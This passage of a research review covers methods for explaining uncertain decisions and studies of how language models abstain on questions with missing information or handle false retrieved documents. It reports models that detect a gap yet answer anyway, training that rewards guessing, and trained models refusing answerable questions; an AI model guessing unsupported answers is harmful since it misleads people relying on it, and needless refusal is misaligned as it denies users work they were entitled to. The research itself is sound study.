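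Another approach divides the uncertainty among the inputs, much as feature attribution divides the prediction. *Explaining Predictive Uncertainty with Information Theoretic Shapley Values* (Watson, O'Hara and colleagues, 2023) adapts Shapley values for this purpose and lists choosing what to measure next as one use. Bley and colleagues developed a simpler method for ensembles, which calculates attributions for each network and measures how much each input's attribution varies between networks. If the attributions from three networks are 0.1, 0.6 and 1.1 for lactate and 0.4, 0.5 and 0.6 for heart rate, the variances are 0.167 and 0.007, so lactate is the main source of disagreement. These variances leave out the disagreement that comes from the two attributions varying together, which is 0.067 of a total of 0.24.

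In *No Single Metric Tells the Whole Story*, Schiller, Chiaburu and colleagues (2026) tested versions of Bley's method on data about wine quality and handwritten digits. Agreement between the versions was low, so different versions may attribute the uncertainty to different inputs. The researchers also point out that the calculation is not valid for LIME or for the versions of SHAP that use random sampling.

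Staff also need to know what kind of information would reduce the uncertainty. *Tracing sources of epistemic uncertainty in deep learning predictions* (Nodet and George, 2026) uses one estimate that responds to noisy training data and another that responds to a shortage of similar cases. If similar past patients had mixed outcomes, a new kind of measurement might separate them. If there were hardly any similar patients, the developers need more cases, and the treating doctor would do better to ask a colleague.

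All these methods start from the model's estimate of its own uncertainty, so they have no uncertainty to explain when the networks in an ensemble make the same mistake.

### Weighing each piece of evidence

When a system calculates with probabilities, it can show how much each piece of evidence contributed. The calculation uses odds, the probability that a claim is true divided by the probability that it is false. Fox, Krause and Elvang-Gøransson (1993), in *Argumentation as a General Framework for Uncertain Reasoning*, use this ratio to make a gain in confidence explicit. Taking logarithms turns the gains into amounts that one can add. For sepsis *S* and evidence *E*, Bayes' theorem gives

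log [P(*S* | *E*) / P(not *S* | *E*)] = log [P(*S*) / P(not *S*)] + log [P(*E* | *S*) / P(*E* | not *S*)]

The last term is the weight of evidence. It is positive if the evidence is more likely in patients with sepsis than in those without, negative if it is less likely, and zero if it is equally likely in both groups. A fresh positive test is eight times as likely in patients with sepsis (80% compared with 10%), so its weight is log 8, or 2.08 with natural logarithms. The weight of the old test is the rise in log-odds when the probability of sepsis goes from 10% to 28.5%.

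| Evidence | Weight | Resulting log-odds | Probability of sepsis |
|---|---|---|---|
| No test | 0 | −2.20 | 10% |
| Fresh positive test | +2.08 | −0.12 | 47% |
| Positive test, twelve hours old | +1.28 | −0.92 | 28.5% |

The treatment threshold of 25% corresponds to log-odds of −1.10, so the evidence has to add at least 1.10 to justify treatment. The old test adds 1.28, which is barely enough. If the chance that it is still informative is between 20% and 80%, its weight is between 0.64 and 1.78. A doctor can see from these numbers that the test supports a diagnosis of sepsis, how much the test's age weakens that evidence, and how close the decision is.

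A missing test can have a weight too. Suppose doctors order a lactate test for 80% of patients with sepsis and 40% of the others. A missing test is then a third as likely in patients with sepsis (20% compared with 60%), which gives it a weight of −1.10. If the system lists this as "lactate not ordered", the doctor can see that the reassurance is based on colleagues' decisions rather than a laboratory result, and can disregard it if nobody had time to order tests that night.

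The arithmetic follows from Bayes' theorem, but the figures that go into it need experimental support, and errors are easy to make when evidence overlaps. If someone copies a fresh positive result into a second record and the system counts both, the weight doubles to 4.16 and the probability of sepsis rises from 47% to 88%. The copy should have a weight of zero because it adds no information. In general, each weight has to take account of the evidence already counted, and hospitals seldom have enough data to estimate this for every combination. When two tests partly overlap, the one counted first gets the credit for the shared evidence. Shapley values avoid this dependence on order by averaging over all orders.

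### Arguments and counter-arguments

Often nobody has the figures needed to calculate a weight. A hospital, for example, is unlikely to know how often a pharmacist's report is right when it contradicts an old record. Computational argumentation can handle such conflicts with rules about which arguments defeat which.

In the system Fox and colleagues describe, an argument consists of a claim, the grounds for it and a label for how much confidence the argument provides. The label can be a number or a symbol, such as + for some support and ++ for certainty. One argument can attack another by rebutting its claim (supporting the opposite) or by discounting the argument (attacking its grounds). An attack succeeds only if no surviving argument defeats the attacking argument.

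Suppose the doctor decides to treat the triage patient for sepsis and considers penicillin.

| Argument | Grounds | What it attacks |
|---|---|---|
| A. The patient is not allergic to penicillin | A five-year-old record lists no allergies | Nothing |
| B. The record is out of date on allergies | The patient's pharmacist, a reliable source, reports a reaction last year | The grounds of A |
| C. The pharmacist's report is about someone else | The date of birth on the report does not match | The grounds of B |

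If the system has only A and B, nothing attacks B, so B defeats A. No argument then supports the claim that penicillin is safe. If staff discover the wrong date of birth, C defeats B and A is accepted again. The system can report all of this, so the doctor can see that the date of birth is what to check.

A survives because nobody has a good objection to it, but that doesn't make the five-year-old record good evidence for it. A system that listed only the surviving arguments would make the record look as reliable as one from yesterday, so each argument needs to keep its date and confidence label.

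Fox and colleagues also combine the strengths of several arguments for one claim. Two arguments that a patient has cancer, with strengths of 0.7 and 0.5, together have a strength of 0.7 + 0.5 − 0.7 × 0.5 = 0.85. This formula treats the arguments as independent, so, like adding weights, it can count the same evidence twice.

#### Pessimistic decisions

*Using arguments for making decisions* (Amgoud and Prade, 2004) extends the approach from beliefs to actions. Its example is deciding whether to take an umbrella when the sky is cloudy. The most important goal is to stay dry, and a lesser one is not having to carry anything. Suppose that, on a scale from 0 to 1, staying dry has an importance of 1, carrying nothing has an importance of 0.4, and the certainty that clouds bring rain is 0.3.

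The pessimistic rule uses arguments in favour of each action. An argument is only as strong as its least certain premise, and it loses strength according to the most important goal the action fails to secure. Taking the umbrella certainly keeps the person dry and misses only the lesser goal, so its strength is 1 − 0.4 = 0.6. Leaving it at home does not secure the most important goal, so its strength is 0. The rule therefore favours taking the umbrella.

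The optimistic rule favours the action with the weaker arguments against it. The argument against leaving the umbrella depends on rain, which has a certainty of only 0.3, so leaving it scores 1 − 0.3 = 0.7. Taking it scores 0.6 because it is certainly a burden, so the rule favours leaving it at home.

The pessimistic choice would be the same if the certainty of rain were 0.1, because the rule requires a reason to believe that the person will stay dry. This suits the penicillin decision while B stands. No argument that penicillin is safe survives, so the rule favours another antibiotic if a suitable one is available. If every option carries a risk that nobody can rule out, the rule gives little help, and the hospital needs the probability and severity of each possible harm to choose between them.

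*A unified setting for inference and decision* (Amgoud, 2005) gives arguments about beliefs priority over arguments about actions, because a decision is well supported only if the beliefs behind it are. It then ranks arguments for actions by the lower of two scores, the certainty of the beliefs and the importance of the goal. On a scale from 0 to 5, an argument with a certainty of 3 and an importance of 2 ranks above one with a certainty of 1 and an importance of 5, because its lower score is 2 rather than 1.

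That ranking could be dangerous when a rare outcome is very harmful. A weakly supported warning that a target is a school could rank below a fairly certain argument about a minor military advantage. Amgoud acknowledges that the rule is open to discussion. Expected loss handles such cases better because a large enough harm can outweigh a low probability.

The support for these methods is mainly mathematical. Amgoud and Prade prove that, when the knowledge and goals contain no contradictions, their rules agree with an established theory of decisions under uncertainty. This shows that the rules are coherent, but not that doctors who see the arguments make better decisions.

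### Keeping a record of beliefs

A robot or software agent makes many decisions in a row, often when it cannot observe the facts that matter most. Engineers describe such tasks as partially observable Markov decision processes, or POMDPs. The agent keeps a belief, which is a probability for each possible state of its surroundings, and updates it after every action and observation. If the system stores each belief, a reviewer can later see the probabilities the agent was using when it acted.

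Chattopadhayay and Halder (2026), in *Belief-State Engine*, use a separate program to calculate the belief and show a language model only the resulting probabilities. One of their tests is a standard puzzle with a tiger behind one of two doors. Opening the safe door earns 10 points and opening the other loses 100. Listening costs 1 point and indicates the tiger's position correctly 85% of the time. After one sound, opening the door that seems safe has an expected value of

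0.85 × 10 − 0.15 × 100 = −6.5

After two sounds that agree, the probability of being right rises to 97% and the expected value to about 6.7, so it is worth listening again before opening a door.

With the separate program, an agent based on GPT-4o chose the safe door in 38 of 40 attempts. An agent that saw only the latest sound and one that kept notes on its beliefs in ordinary language each succeeded in 32. Both always opened a door immediately. The advantage may be smaller, since the agent with the separate program succeeded in only 21 of 25 attempts in another set of runs. It also had no clear advantage in a second task, a simulated attack on a computer network. GPT-4o dates from 2024, and newer models may need less help.

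Another test gives good evidence that the agent was using the belief in the record, because changing the belief changed the agent's behaviour. When the researchers stopped the program from using the sounds, the recorded belief stayed at 50% for each door, and the agent was still listening when time ran out in 23 of 25 attempts. However, the record does not show how the language model got from the probabilities to its choice.

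The belief also depends on a correct description of the task. If the sounds were actually right only 70% of the time, two matching sounds would be right 84% of the time, but the record would show 97%. The agent would open the door when it should have kept listening, and the record would appear to justify the decision.

#### Compact trees for long policies

A record of beliefs shows what the agent took to be true at each step, but not its general plan. That plan may be a set of tables that list an action for every observation, plus tables that specify when to switch from one set of actions to another. *Explainable Representation of Finite-Memory Policies for POMDPs using Decision Trees* (Azeem, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2024) converts these tables into decision trees that produce exactly the same behaviour. On one set of test problems, the trees for switching were 13.5 times smaller than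 the tables on average, and the trees for choosing actions were 1.7 times smaller.

In one problem, a rover with little fuel has to cross a slippery grid without hitting an obstacle. Its original plan had 50 table rows for actions and 555 for switching. The trees showed that the rover starts by circling south, east, north and west. It either returns to its starting corner to refuel or slips and reaches a fuel station in the middle of the grid.

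The researchers had to work out this description from the trees by hand. They used tree size as a measure of how easy a tree is to understand, but did not test this on users. A short tree also does not show whether the rover's fuel gauge is accurate.

#### When parts of a car disagree

*Anomaly Detection Through Explanations* (Gilpin, 2020) describes a system for machines whose parts give conflicting information. Each part has a monitor that checks the part's output against common-sense rules and records reasons for accepting or doubting it. Another program, the synthesiser, compares these reasons and settles conflicts using a ranked list of priorities. For a self-driving car, the priorities are, in order, passenger safety, passengers' sense of safety, their comfort and efficiency.

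Gilpin tested the system on a simulation of the March 2018 crash in which an Uber test car killed a pedestrian walking a bicycle in Tempe, Arizona. The car's sensors first detected the pedestrian about six seconds before impact, but its software classified the pedestrian as an unknown object, then as a vehicle and then as a bicycle.

| Part of the car | What its monitor found | Recommendation |
|---|---|---|
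| Vision | The labels for the object are inconsistent | Give the labels less weight |
| LiDAR, a laser sensor | A large object is moving nearby | Avoid it |
| Driving controls | The car has been travelling fast and straight | Continue |

The system's rules class a large moving object near the car as a threat to passenger safety, so the synthesiser favoured the LiDAR data and recommended slowing down and swerving. It did not discard the vision data completely, because the changing labels indicated that something was there. An engineer can trace the recommendation back to each of these reasons and remove any that prove false.

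The simulation was partly artificial, since Gilpin supplied the changing labels and adjusted the LiDAR data to account for the bicycle. A better explanation might not have prevented the real crash. The car's software determined 1.3 seconds before impact that emergency braking was necessary, but Uber had disabled emergency braking while the computer was driving. The list of priorities is also a concern because it mentions only people inside the car, so the system protects a pedestrian only when the pedestrian also counts as a threat to the passengers.

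In a larger test, Gilpin added wrong labels and slightly wrong sizes to real driving data with 18,538 labelled objects. Reporting every error that a monitor found gave the correct result in 85.6% of cases. Always trusting the same part of the car raised this to 88.9%, and using the safety priority raised it to 93.5%. The share of missed errors fell from 7.3% to 1.7%. The errors were random, so the test does not show how the system would handle faults that affect several sensors at once, such as those caused by heavy rain.

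### Using these methods with neural networks

Readable models may be too inaccurate for images and text. The tests by Stempfle and colleagues used tables with no more than 42 features, each meaningful by itself, such as age or blood pressure. A single pixel in an X-ray means almost nothing, so a short decision tree based on pixels is unlikely to work well.

Designers can instead let a neural network read the image and treat its answer as one piece of evidence. Suppose that, on sharp X-rays, a network detects pneumonia in 80% of patients who have it and wrongly reports it in 10% of those who don't. On blurred X-rays, the figures are 60% and 30%. A positive answer has a weight of 2.08 for a sharp image and 0.69 for a blurred one, and the system can show the doctor these weights. This approach may reduce accuracy, because the network can no longer combine details in the image with the rest of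 the patient's record. It also doesn't show how the network reaches its answer, so the justification has to include the network's measured accuracy on similar images.

The other objection is that hand-built arguments take a lot of work and may not match what a learned model computed. Gilpin's system needs new monitors and rules for each kind of machine, and someone has to set the priorities. This work is easier to justify for a system that makes one type of dangerous decision many times than for a general assistant. Some rules about evidence can also be reused. For example, a check that a report has the right date of birth works for allergies, blood tests and scans.

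The mismatch with the model is the more serious problem, because arguments that another program writes afterwards may have had no influence on the recommendation. Designers can avoid this by making the arguments part of the decision, for example by using them to select which records the network receives. If the pharmacist's report defeats the old allergy record, the network never receives that record, and the explanation of why it was excluded is true by design. Developers can test an argument's influence by removing it and checking whether the output changes, much as Chattopadhayay and Halder did by blocking the sounds.

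### How the methods compare

The table scores each method against the six requirements for a grounded justification. The scores are judgements, and they assume that developers use each method on a system it suits.

| Requirement | Feature attribution | Avoiding missing values | Explaining uncertainty | Weight of evidence | Argumentation | Belief records |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence and source | Partly | Partly | Partly | Yes | Yes | Yes |
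| Quality and gaps | No | Partly | Partly | Partly | Yes | Partly |
| Faithful step to the conclusion | Partly | Yes | Partly | Yes | Partly | Partly |
| Remaining uncertainty | No | No | Partly | Partly | Partly | Partly |
| Why this action | No | No | No | Partly | Yes | Partly |
| What would change it | No | Partly | Partly | Yes | Yes | Partly |

Feature attribution scores worst because it names inputs without showing where they came from or whether anyone measured them. Explanations of uncertainty and models that avoid missing values also name inputs without their sources. In the other three methods, each item in the explanation can link to a record.

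Argumentation scores best on quality because an attack on a claim's grounds can describe any defect that someone can put into words. Weights cover only defects for which the hospital has figures, and a belief record covers sensor error if the designers described that error correctly.

The faithfulness scores depend on how the system makes its decision. If it uses a single decision tree or a sum of weights, showing that calculation is enough for a faithful explanation. Argumentation would get a "yes" if the arguments alone determined the decision, and a "no" if another program wrote them afterwards.

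Only argumentation fully covers the reasons for an action, because its decision rules include goals and their importance. Weights can show how far the evidence is from the treatment threshold, but the hospital has to justify the threshold separately. Gilpin's priorities give some of the reasons for a car's actions.

No method is rated "yes" for showing remaining uncertainty, because none shows by itself whether a probability comes from data or from a guess. The simplest remedy is to give each weight a range and state the source of the range. For the triage patient, the entry would be "positive test, twelve hours old: +1.28, possibly 0.64 to 1.78, based on the staff's estimate".

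## Whether language models notice that information is missing

A hospital database has a field for lactate, so software can detect when the value is missing. A question in ordinary language has no such fields, so a language model, which learns from huge amounts of text to produce more of it, has to infer from the question's meaning that something is missing.

Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *AbstentionBench*, give the example of a dog owner whose vet has prescribed 5 mg of prednisone per kilogram, and who asks how much to give. The answer depends on the dog's weight, which the owner has not mentioned. The question tests three abilities:

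1. Detection: recognising that the question does not contain enough information to calculate the dose.
2. Abstention: declining to name a dose for that reason.
3. Saying what is missing: telling the owner that the dose depends on the dog's weight.

A model can notice that information is missing and still answer. For example, it might note in its working that the dog's weight is unknown, assume 10 kg and answer "50 mg". If it abstains by saying only "I can't answer that", the owner has to guess why. A more useful reply would explain that the dose is 5 mg per kilogram of body weight and ask for the dog's weight.

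### Detecting a gap and answering anyway

Kirichenko and colleagues tested 20 models from 2024 and early 2025 on more than 35,000 questions from 20 datasets. Some questions lacked a necessary fact, while others rested on a false assumption or had no known answer. The researchers made some of the unanswerable questions by deleting everything before the final question in mathematics and science problems. Another language model judged whether each reply was an abstention, and it was 88% accurate on a sample that people had labelled.

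Even the best models often answered when they should have abstained, and on one set of medical questions some almost never abstained. Model size made little difference, with the 8-billion and 405-billion-parameter Llama models doing about equally well.

Reasoning models, which developers train to write out long working before they answer, were worse at abstaining. Two of them abstained 24% less on average than the same models before that training. They abstained less even in mathematics, where reasoning training helps most. Their working often expressed doubt, but their final answers were still definite. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) similarly found that reasoning models internally distinguish solvable from unsolvable problems but fail to abstain on the unsolvable ones.

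*Bridging the Detection-to-Abstention Gap in Reasoning Models under Insufficient Information* (Gu, Li and colleagues, May 2026) measured detection and abstention separately. A DeepSeek model detected the gap in 45% of questions with missing information but abstained in only 19%. A Qwen model detected it in 53% and abstained in 21%. Both models therefore abstained in only about four in ten of the cases where they had detected the problem. The researchers counted a detection when the model's written reasoning mentioned the gap, so they would have missed any detection the model did not write down.

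People seem to notice missing information more reliably than language models do. Tsvilodub, Höth and colleagues (2026) analysed answers from 83 people to a mix of answerable and unanswerable questions in *Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models*. Reasoning models from six families all abstained less reliably than these people, even though the models were told that information might be missing. When the models identified the gap, they did so within about the first quarter of their reasoning. The comparison slightly favours the people, who had seen examples of both kinds of question and only had to choose between two labels.

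### A test with medical exam questions

In *When Confidence Fails*, Tahermazandarani, Mahmood and colleagues (2026) replaced the correct option in 500 multiple-choice questions from Indian medical entrance exams with "insufficient information to determine the correct answer". The study appeared in August 2026, but the newest model it tested was GPT-5, from August 2025. GPT-4o chose the new option in 38% of cases, GPT-5 in 19% and LLaMA-3 in 16%. However, GPT-5 was less confident in its mistakes, giving a wrong answer with a stated confidence above 80% in 19% of cases, compared with 43% for GPT-4o.

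These figures are limited evidence of how models handle missing patient information, because the researchers removed the right answer but kept the patient's details. A doctor who knew the right drug would say it was not on the list, which is different from having too little information to choose. The researchers also added warnings that clinical details might be incomplete, which hardly changed the models' accuracy or confidence. But the researchers had not removed any details, so ignoring the warnings was not necessarily a mistake.

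### Why training can favour guessing

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that models guess because common tests reward guessing. Suppose a test gives 1 point for a right answer and 0 points for both a wrong answer and "I don't know". A model with probability *p* of being right scores *p* points on average if it answers and none if it abstains, so answering is better whenever *p* is above zero. Even a random guess at someone's birthday, with a 1 in 365 chance of being right, has a higher average score than "I don't know". Nine of the ten popular tests that the researchers examined gave no credit for "I don't know", and the tenth gave partial credit.

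They propose telling the model to answer only if its confidence is above a threshold *t*, and deducting *t*/(1 − *t*) points for a wrong answer. The expected score for answering is then

*p* − (1 − *p*) × *t*/(1 − *t*)

which is positive only if *p* is greater than *t*. With a threshold of 0.9, a mistake loses 9 points. A model that is 95% likely to be right expects 0.5 points from answering, while one that is 50% likely to be right expects to lose 4. This is Chow's rule in the form of an exam score.

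The mathematics shows that such tests reward guessing, but not how much they affect real models. Developers use test scores to choose between training methods, and they often use the same right-or-wrong scoring as the reward in reinforcement learning, which adjusts a model to earn more reward. Kirichenko and colleagues tested one model after each stage of its training and found that abstention mostly improved in the earlier stages but fell in the last one, which rewarded verifiably correct answers. Results from one model are limited evidence, but they are consistent with the argument.

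### Rewarding questions and conditional answers

If scoring is part of the cause, different rewards should help. *Ask, Condition or Abstain* (Tong, Zhang and colleagues, August 2026) sorts replies to a question with missing information into five types, illustrated below with the dog question.

| Type of reply | Example | Reward in training | Score in the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asks for the missing fact | "What does she weigh?" | 1.0 | 100 |
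| Gives a conditional answer | "5 mg times her weight in kilograms" | 0.6 | 75 |
| Abstains | "There isn't enough information" | 0.3 | 50 |
| States an assumption | "If she weighs 10 kg, give 50 mg" | −0.3 | 25 |
| Guesses without saying so | "50 mg" | −1.0 | 0 |

The researchers made 120,000 training problems by removing or altering a necessary condition in complete problems. In one example from their test, a pupil answers all ten problems in a contest and scores 29. In the original version, a right answer earns 5 points and a wrong one loses 2, so the pupil got seven right. The altered version leaves out how many points each answer earns or loses. A model can still reply that if a right answer earns *a* points and a wrong one loses *b*, the number right is (29 + 10*b*)/(*a* + *b*).

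These are the average scores on 274 test problems that people had checked:

| Training | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-14B |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 22.8 | 29.2 |
| Rewarded only for right answers | 8.7 | 5.3 |
| Also rewarded for "I don't know" | 48.7 | 49.4 |
| Rewarded for the types in the table above | 51.7 | 57.2 |

Rewarding only right answers made both Qwen models much worse, as Kalai and colleagues' argument predicts. But the same training raised a Llama model's score slightly, from 3.3 to 6.2. GPT-5, which the researchers tested without extra training, scored 20.

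The 8-billion-parameter Qwen model scored 51.7, only 1.7 points more than a model would score by abstaining on every test problem. The new method also had an advantage because its rewards used the same five categories as the test.

The order of the rewards is also debatable, because asking is the best reply only if someone can answer. On the crowded night in the triage example, nobody can take a fresh blood sample in time, so a conditional answer would help staff more than a question. When it is unclear whether anyone can reply, a model can ask the question and give a conditional answer as well.

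#### Judging first and solving second

Gu and colleagues trained models to first write whether a question is answerable. If the model judges it unanswerable, it must stop and abstain. Otherwise it solves the problem. The training rewards replies that follow this order and match the judgement, and deducts a point for refusing an answerable question.

| Version | DeepSeek: detected | DeepSeek: abstained | Qwen: detected | Qwen: abstained |
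|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 45.3% | 18.6% | 52.9% | 21.1% |
| Instructed to check for missing information | 56.5% | 52.7% | 72.8% | 65.8% |
| Trained with rewards for the outcome only | 64.7% | 52.7% | 69.4% | 63.6% |
| Trained to judge first | 88.7% | 88.5% | 72.9% | 72.4% |

The training almost eliminated the gap between detecting that a question is unanswerable and declining to answer it, partly because it rewards a model for stopping once it has written "unanswerable". The Qwen model's main remaining problem is detection. It did no better at this after training than with a simple instruction, and it still answered more than a quarter of the unanswerable questions. The habit of stopping appears to carry over to other subjects, since the training problems were mostly mathematical and the tests also covered history, science and medical diagnosis.

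Tsvilodub and colleagues tried to stop models from reasoning on after they had found the gap. If the working has *n* sentences and first mentions missing information in sentence *k*, the reward is

0.5 + 0.5 × (1 if the reply is right, otherwise 0) − 0.5 × (*n* − *k*)/*n*

A model that finds the gap in sentence 10 of its 40 sentences of reasoning and correctly abstains earns a reward of 0.625, but it would have earned 1 if it had stopped at sentence 10. A model could also raise its reward by mentioning the gap later, but in practice the models shortened their reasoning.

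Across four small models, this training raised the abstention rate on unanswerable questions by about 15 to 18 percentage points, depending on which of the paper's two averages is used. The share of answerable questions the models got right fell by about 3 points, compared with 9 points under a simple penalty for long reasoning.

### When absence from a record is evidence

A model would also be wrong to abstain whenever a record does not mention something. If a doctor asks whether a patient is allergic to penicillin, the right answer is "no" when a complete list of the patient's drug allergies does not include it, but "unknown" when the list covers only food allergies or only what the patient mentioned at one visit. *When Absence Is Evidence* (Min, Edemacu and colleagues, 2026) gives the general rule that a missing entry justifies "no" only if the source is complete and covers everything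 the question asks about.

In August 2026 the researchers reported tests of three models on 2,500 pairs of artificial cases. The two cases in each pair had the same question and the same listed facts, and neither mentioned what the question asked about. They differed only in whether the source covered the whole question. If it did, the correct answer was "no", and if it didn't, the correct answer was "unknown". A model that always gave the same answer would get half the cases wrong. The researchers first asked the question plainly, then explained the rule and told the models to reason step by step.

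| Model | Wrong "no", plain question | Wrong "unknown", plain question | Wrong "no", rule and reasoning | Wrong "unknown", rule and reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 37.2% | 21.6% | 27.9% | 4.4% |
| Gemma-4-12B | 76.0% | 0.9% | 24.8% | 4.9% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 40.8% | 11.8% | 12.4% | 7.8% |

Each percentage is the share of cases where the other answer was right. With the plain question, all three models were more likely to give an unjustified "no" than an unjustified "unknown". An unjustified "no" is usually the more dangerous error when the question is about an allergy or a side effect.

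Explaining the rule and asking for reasoning helped overall, but when the type of source only implied that it was incomplete, the models correctly answered "unknown" just 7% to 22% of the time. Telling the Qwen model to choose "unknown" when in doubt cut its wrong "no" answers from 27% to 13%, but raised its wrong "unknown" answers from 13% to 31%.

The models did much better on real drug labels with clearly marked sections. With the rule and step-by-step reasoning, all three were right at least 94% of the time, whether they saw the full warnings section or only one part of it. Hospitals could therefore prevent many of these errors by labelling each list with what it covers and whether it is complete.

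The test allows only the answers "no" and "unknown", but a missing entry in an incomplete record can still be useful evidence. Suppose 10% of patients are allergic to penicillin and their records list 60% of those allergies, with no false entries. Of 1,000 patients, 40 with the allergy and 900 without it have no entry. A missing entry therefore lowers the chance of an allergy from 10% to about 4%, and a doctor would learn more from that figure than from "unknown".

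### Abstaining with a reason

A program can also wrongly report that nothing matches a request because it cannot search for what the user wants. In *EARS*, Xie, Lu and colleagues (2026) describe a merchant who asked an online shopping platform's assistant for male customers between 30 and 50 years old. The assistant could not search by sex or age, so it looked for customers with the tags "male" and "30-50 years old" and reported that there were none.

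In one assistant, a large model passes each request to a smaller specialised one. The researchers trained the smaller models to give a reason when they abstain, which indicates what the large model should do next.

| Reason for abstaining | What the large model can do |
|---|---|
| The request has several possible meanings | Ask which one the user intended |
| A necessary detail is missing | Ask for that detail |
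| The system does not support the request | Say so and offer an alternative |
| The request went to the wrong specialised model | Send it to the right one |

The share of correct replies from the specialised models rose from 68.5% to 78.9%. Describing the four reasons in the instructions, without training, gave 70.5%. On 2,000 real requests from June 2026, human experts rated 84% of the new system's replies as successful, compared with 71.5% for the old one. When the specialised models abstained, they were right to do so 93% of the time, but they failed to abstain in 30% of the cases where they should have. The study did not compare abstaining with and without a reason, so it is unclear how much of the gain came from the reasons.

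A separate argument for giving reasons is that a bare refusal meets none of the six requirements for a grounded justification. If the model tells the dog owner that the dog's weight is missing, it identifies a gap in the evidence and shows what would change its reply. A conditional answer also shows how the evidence leads to the conclusion and can express the remaining uncertainty. For example, if the owner knows only that the dog weighs between 20 and 25 kg, the formula gives 100 to 125 mg. The model would still have to say where the prescription came from and why waiting for the weight is safer than guessing.

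When a model refuses to answer and cites missing information, that may not be the real reason. Developers can test this by adding the missing fact and asking again. If the model still refuses, the refusal probably had another cause.

### Refusing answerable questions

Models that learn to abstain may also refuse questions they could have answered. After Gu and colleagues trained the DeepSeek model to judge first, it attempted 92.4% of answerable questions instead of all of them, and its correct answers fell from 91.8% to 86.8%. Whether the training is worthwhile depends partly on how often information is missing. The following estimates apply the study's rates to 1,000 questions.

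| Share of questions with missing information | Unsupported answers prevented | Correct answers lost |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 35 | 48 |
| 20% | 140 | 40 |

If just 5% of questions lack information, the training is worthwhile only when giving an unsupported answer does more harm than losing a correct one. That is likely for drug doses but less likely for trivia.

Telling a model to abstain when appropriate can produce too many abstentions in one setting and too few in another. *Twin Worlds* (Nguyen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested this instruction on OpenAI's GPT-5.1. On claims that the model had to check against evidence, the instruction raised the abstention rate from 32% to 84%, but accuracy fell from 63% to 40%, which suggests that many of the new abstentions were wrong. On a second dataset, whose documents were unhelpful or misleading, the model abstained in only 5% of cases without the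 instruction and 39% with it. GPT-5.1, released in November 2025, is the newest flagship model in any of these studies, and later models may behave differently.

Nguyen and colleagues propose a way to check whether an answer came from the documents provided, without relying on the model's own judgement. Suppose someone asks who runs a company, and the answer is not in the documents. The model may give a name it learned in training. The system replaces the names in the question and documents with invented ones, asks the model again, and converts any invented name in the new answer back to the original. If the first answer came from the documents, the new one should match it. The system tries three sets of invented names and abstains unless at least two of the answers match.

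With this check, GPT-5.1 abstained on 70% of the second dataset. It abstained on less than 1% of the questions in two other sets, where its accuracy was at least 93%. It abstained on 35% of the claims and was right on 66%. The check requires several extra answers for each question and works best when the question and evidence contain names that a program can replace. For the dog question, changing the dog's name would not show that her weight is missing.

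## How language models handle unreliable and conflicting sources

A language model can often look up the highest safe dose of a drug, but not the weight of a particular dog. Many assistants look up facts through retrieval. A search program finds documents that seem to match the question, the system gives the model passages from them, and the model writes an answer with citations. A research agent repeats these steps many times, using what it has read to choose each new search.

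Retrieval can correct a model's wrong or outdated knowledge, but the answer then depends on the quality of the retrieved documents. Koganti and Garrido-Lestache Belinchon point out in *Source-Aware Reranking for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) that standard search programs rank documents by how closely they match the meaning of the question and ignore who published them. A false page that closely matches the question can therefore rank above a true one that answers it indirectly.

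### Irrelevant, false and contradictory documents

An irrelevant document contains nothing that answers the question, while a false one gives a wrong answer. Documents may contradict each other because one is wrong, because one is older, or because people disagree about the answer. A system tuned on one kind of source, such as encyclopedia articles, may also misjudge another, such as short extracts from web pages.

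*BeliefRAG* (Pu, 2026) describes a retrieval system that keeps running estimates of how well its documents support an answer, how much they conflict and what is missing. It uses these estimates to decide whether to answer, search again, remove weak passages or abstain. Pu tested the system separately on irrelevant text, false text and a change of source. When 80% of the passages were replaced with irrelevant ones, it still answered 87% of questions correctly, three percentage points less than with clean passages. But when the passages supported a wrong answer, it gave that answer to 25% of questions and the true one to 30%. Simpler retrieval systems gave the wrong answer to between 35% and 41%.

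False text is probably harder for the system to reject because it resembles what the system is searching for. The system's estimate of whether it could answer correctly also became less reliable when the source changed. Pu had tuned this estimate on questions about Wikipedia articles, and its area under the curve fell from 0.775 to 0.651 on web extracts.

Shah (2026), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Fact-Checking LLMs on Multilingual Evidence*, compared the effects of altered and missing evidence. Two small models judged claims using articles by professional fact-checkers, from which another model had removed the verdicts. With no further changes to the articles, Llama 3.1 8B correctly rejected 80% of the false claims in English. Deleting some of the most relevant sentences reduced this to 56%. Changing key details in such sentences reduced it to 22%, and to 17% when Shah changed more of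 them.

These figures are hard to interpret because Shah counted only "refuted" as correct. If an edit made an article support the claim, a model that read it accurately would answer "supported" and be marked wrong. Answering "not enough evidence" after the deletions would also be marked wrong, although it might be the right response. The figures therefore measure how often damaged evidence changes the verdict, not how often the model reasons badly. Altered evidence is nonetheless more dangerous than deleted evidence for the person relying on the verdict, because a model that has learned to abstain when information is missing may notice a deletion, but a careful edit leaves no gap.

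### The effect of one false document

*DRNoise* (2026) tested what research agents do when one document gives a direct but false answer. In one of its 100 tasks, the agent has to find which supplier had a valid safety certificate on 31 March 2024 and delivered all three of its March shipments on time. No true document states the answer, Brindle Components, so the agent has to combine certificate dates with delivery records. Two separate sets of records lead to that answer. The researchers then added a short trade-press review naming a different supplier, Orison Fabrication, and changed nothing else.

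| Model | Correct without the false document | Correct with it | Correct answers that changed to the false one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 96.3% | 26.0% | 72.6% |
| GPT-5.4 | 81.7% | 15.7% | 80.4% |
| MiMo v2.5 | 82.0% | 1.0% | 96.3% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 88.7% | 1.0% | 98.1% |

With a false document present, the accuracy of four models fell by 66 to 88 percentage points. A fifth model, Qwen3-32B, got only 13% of the tasks right even without the false document, so its smaller fall of 7 points does not show that it resisted the false information.

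The agents had not simply failed to find true records. GPT-5.4 found at least one in every task, but with the false document present it made 4.5 searches on average instead of 7.1. It retrieved a complete set of records in 16 tasks instead of 45. The paper includes a simple model of why stopping early does so much damage. Suppose that disproving the false answer takes *m* further searches, and that before each one the agent stops with probability *s* and accepts the false answer. The probability of a wrong answer is then

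1 − (1 − *s*)^*m*

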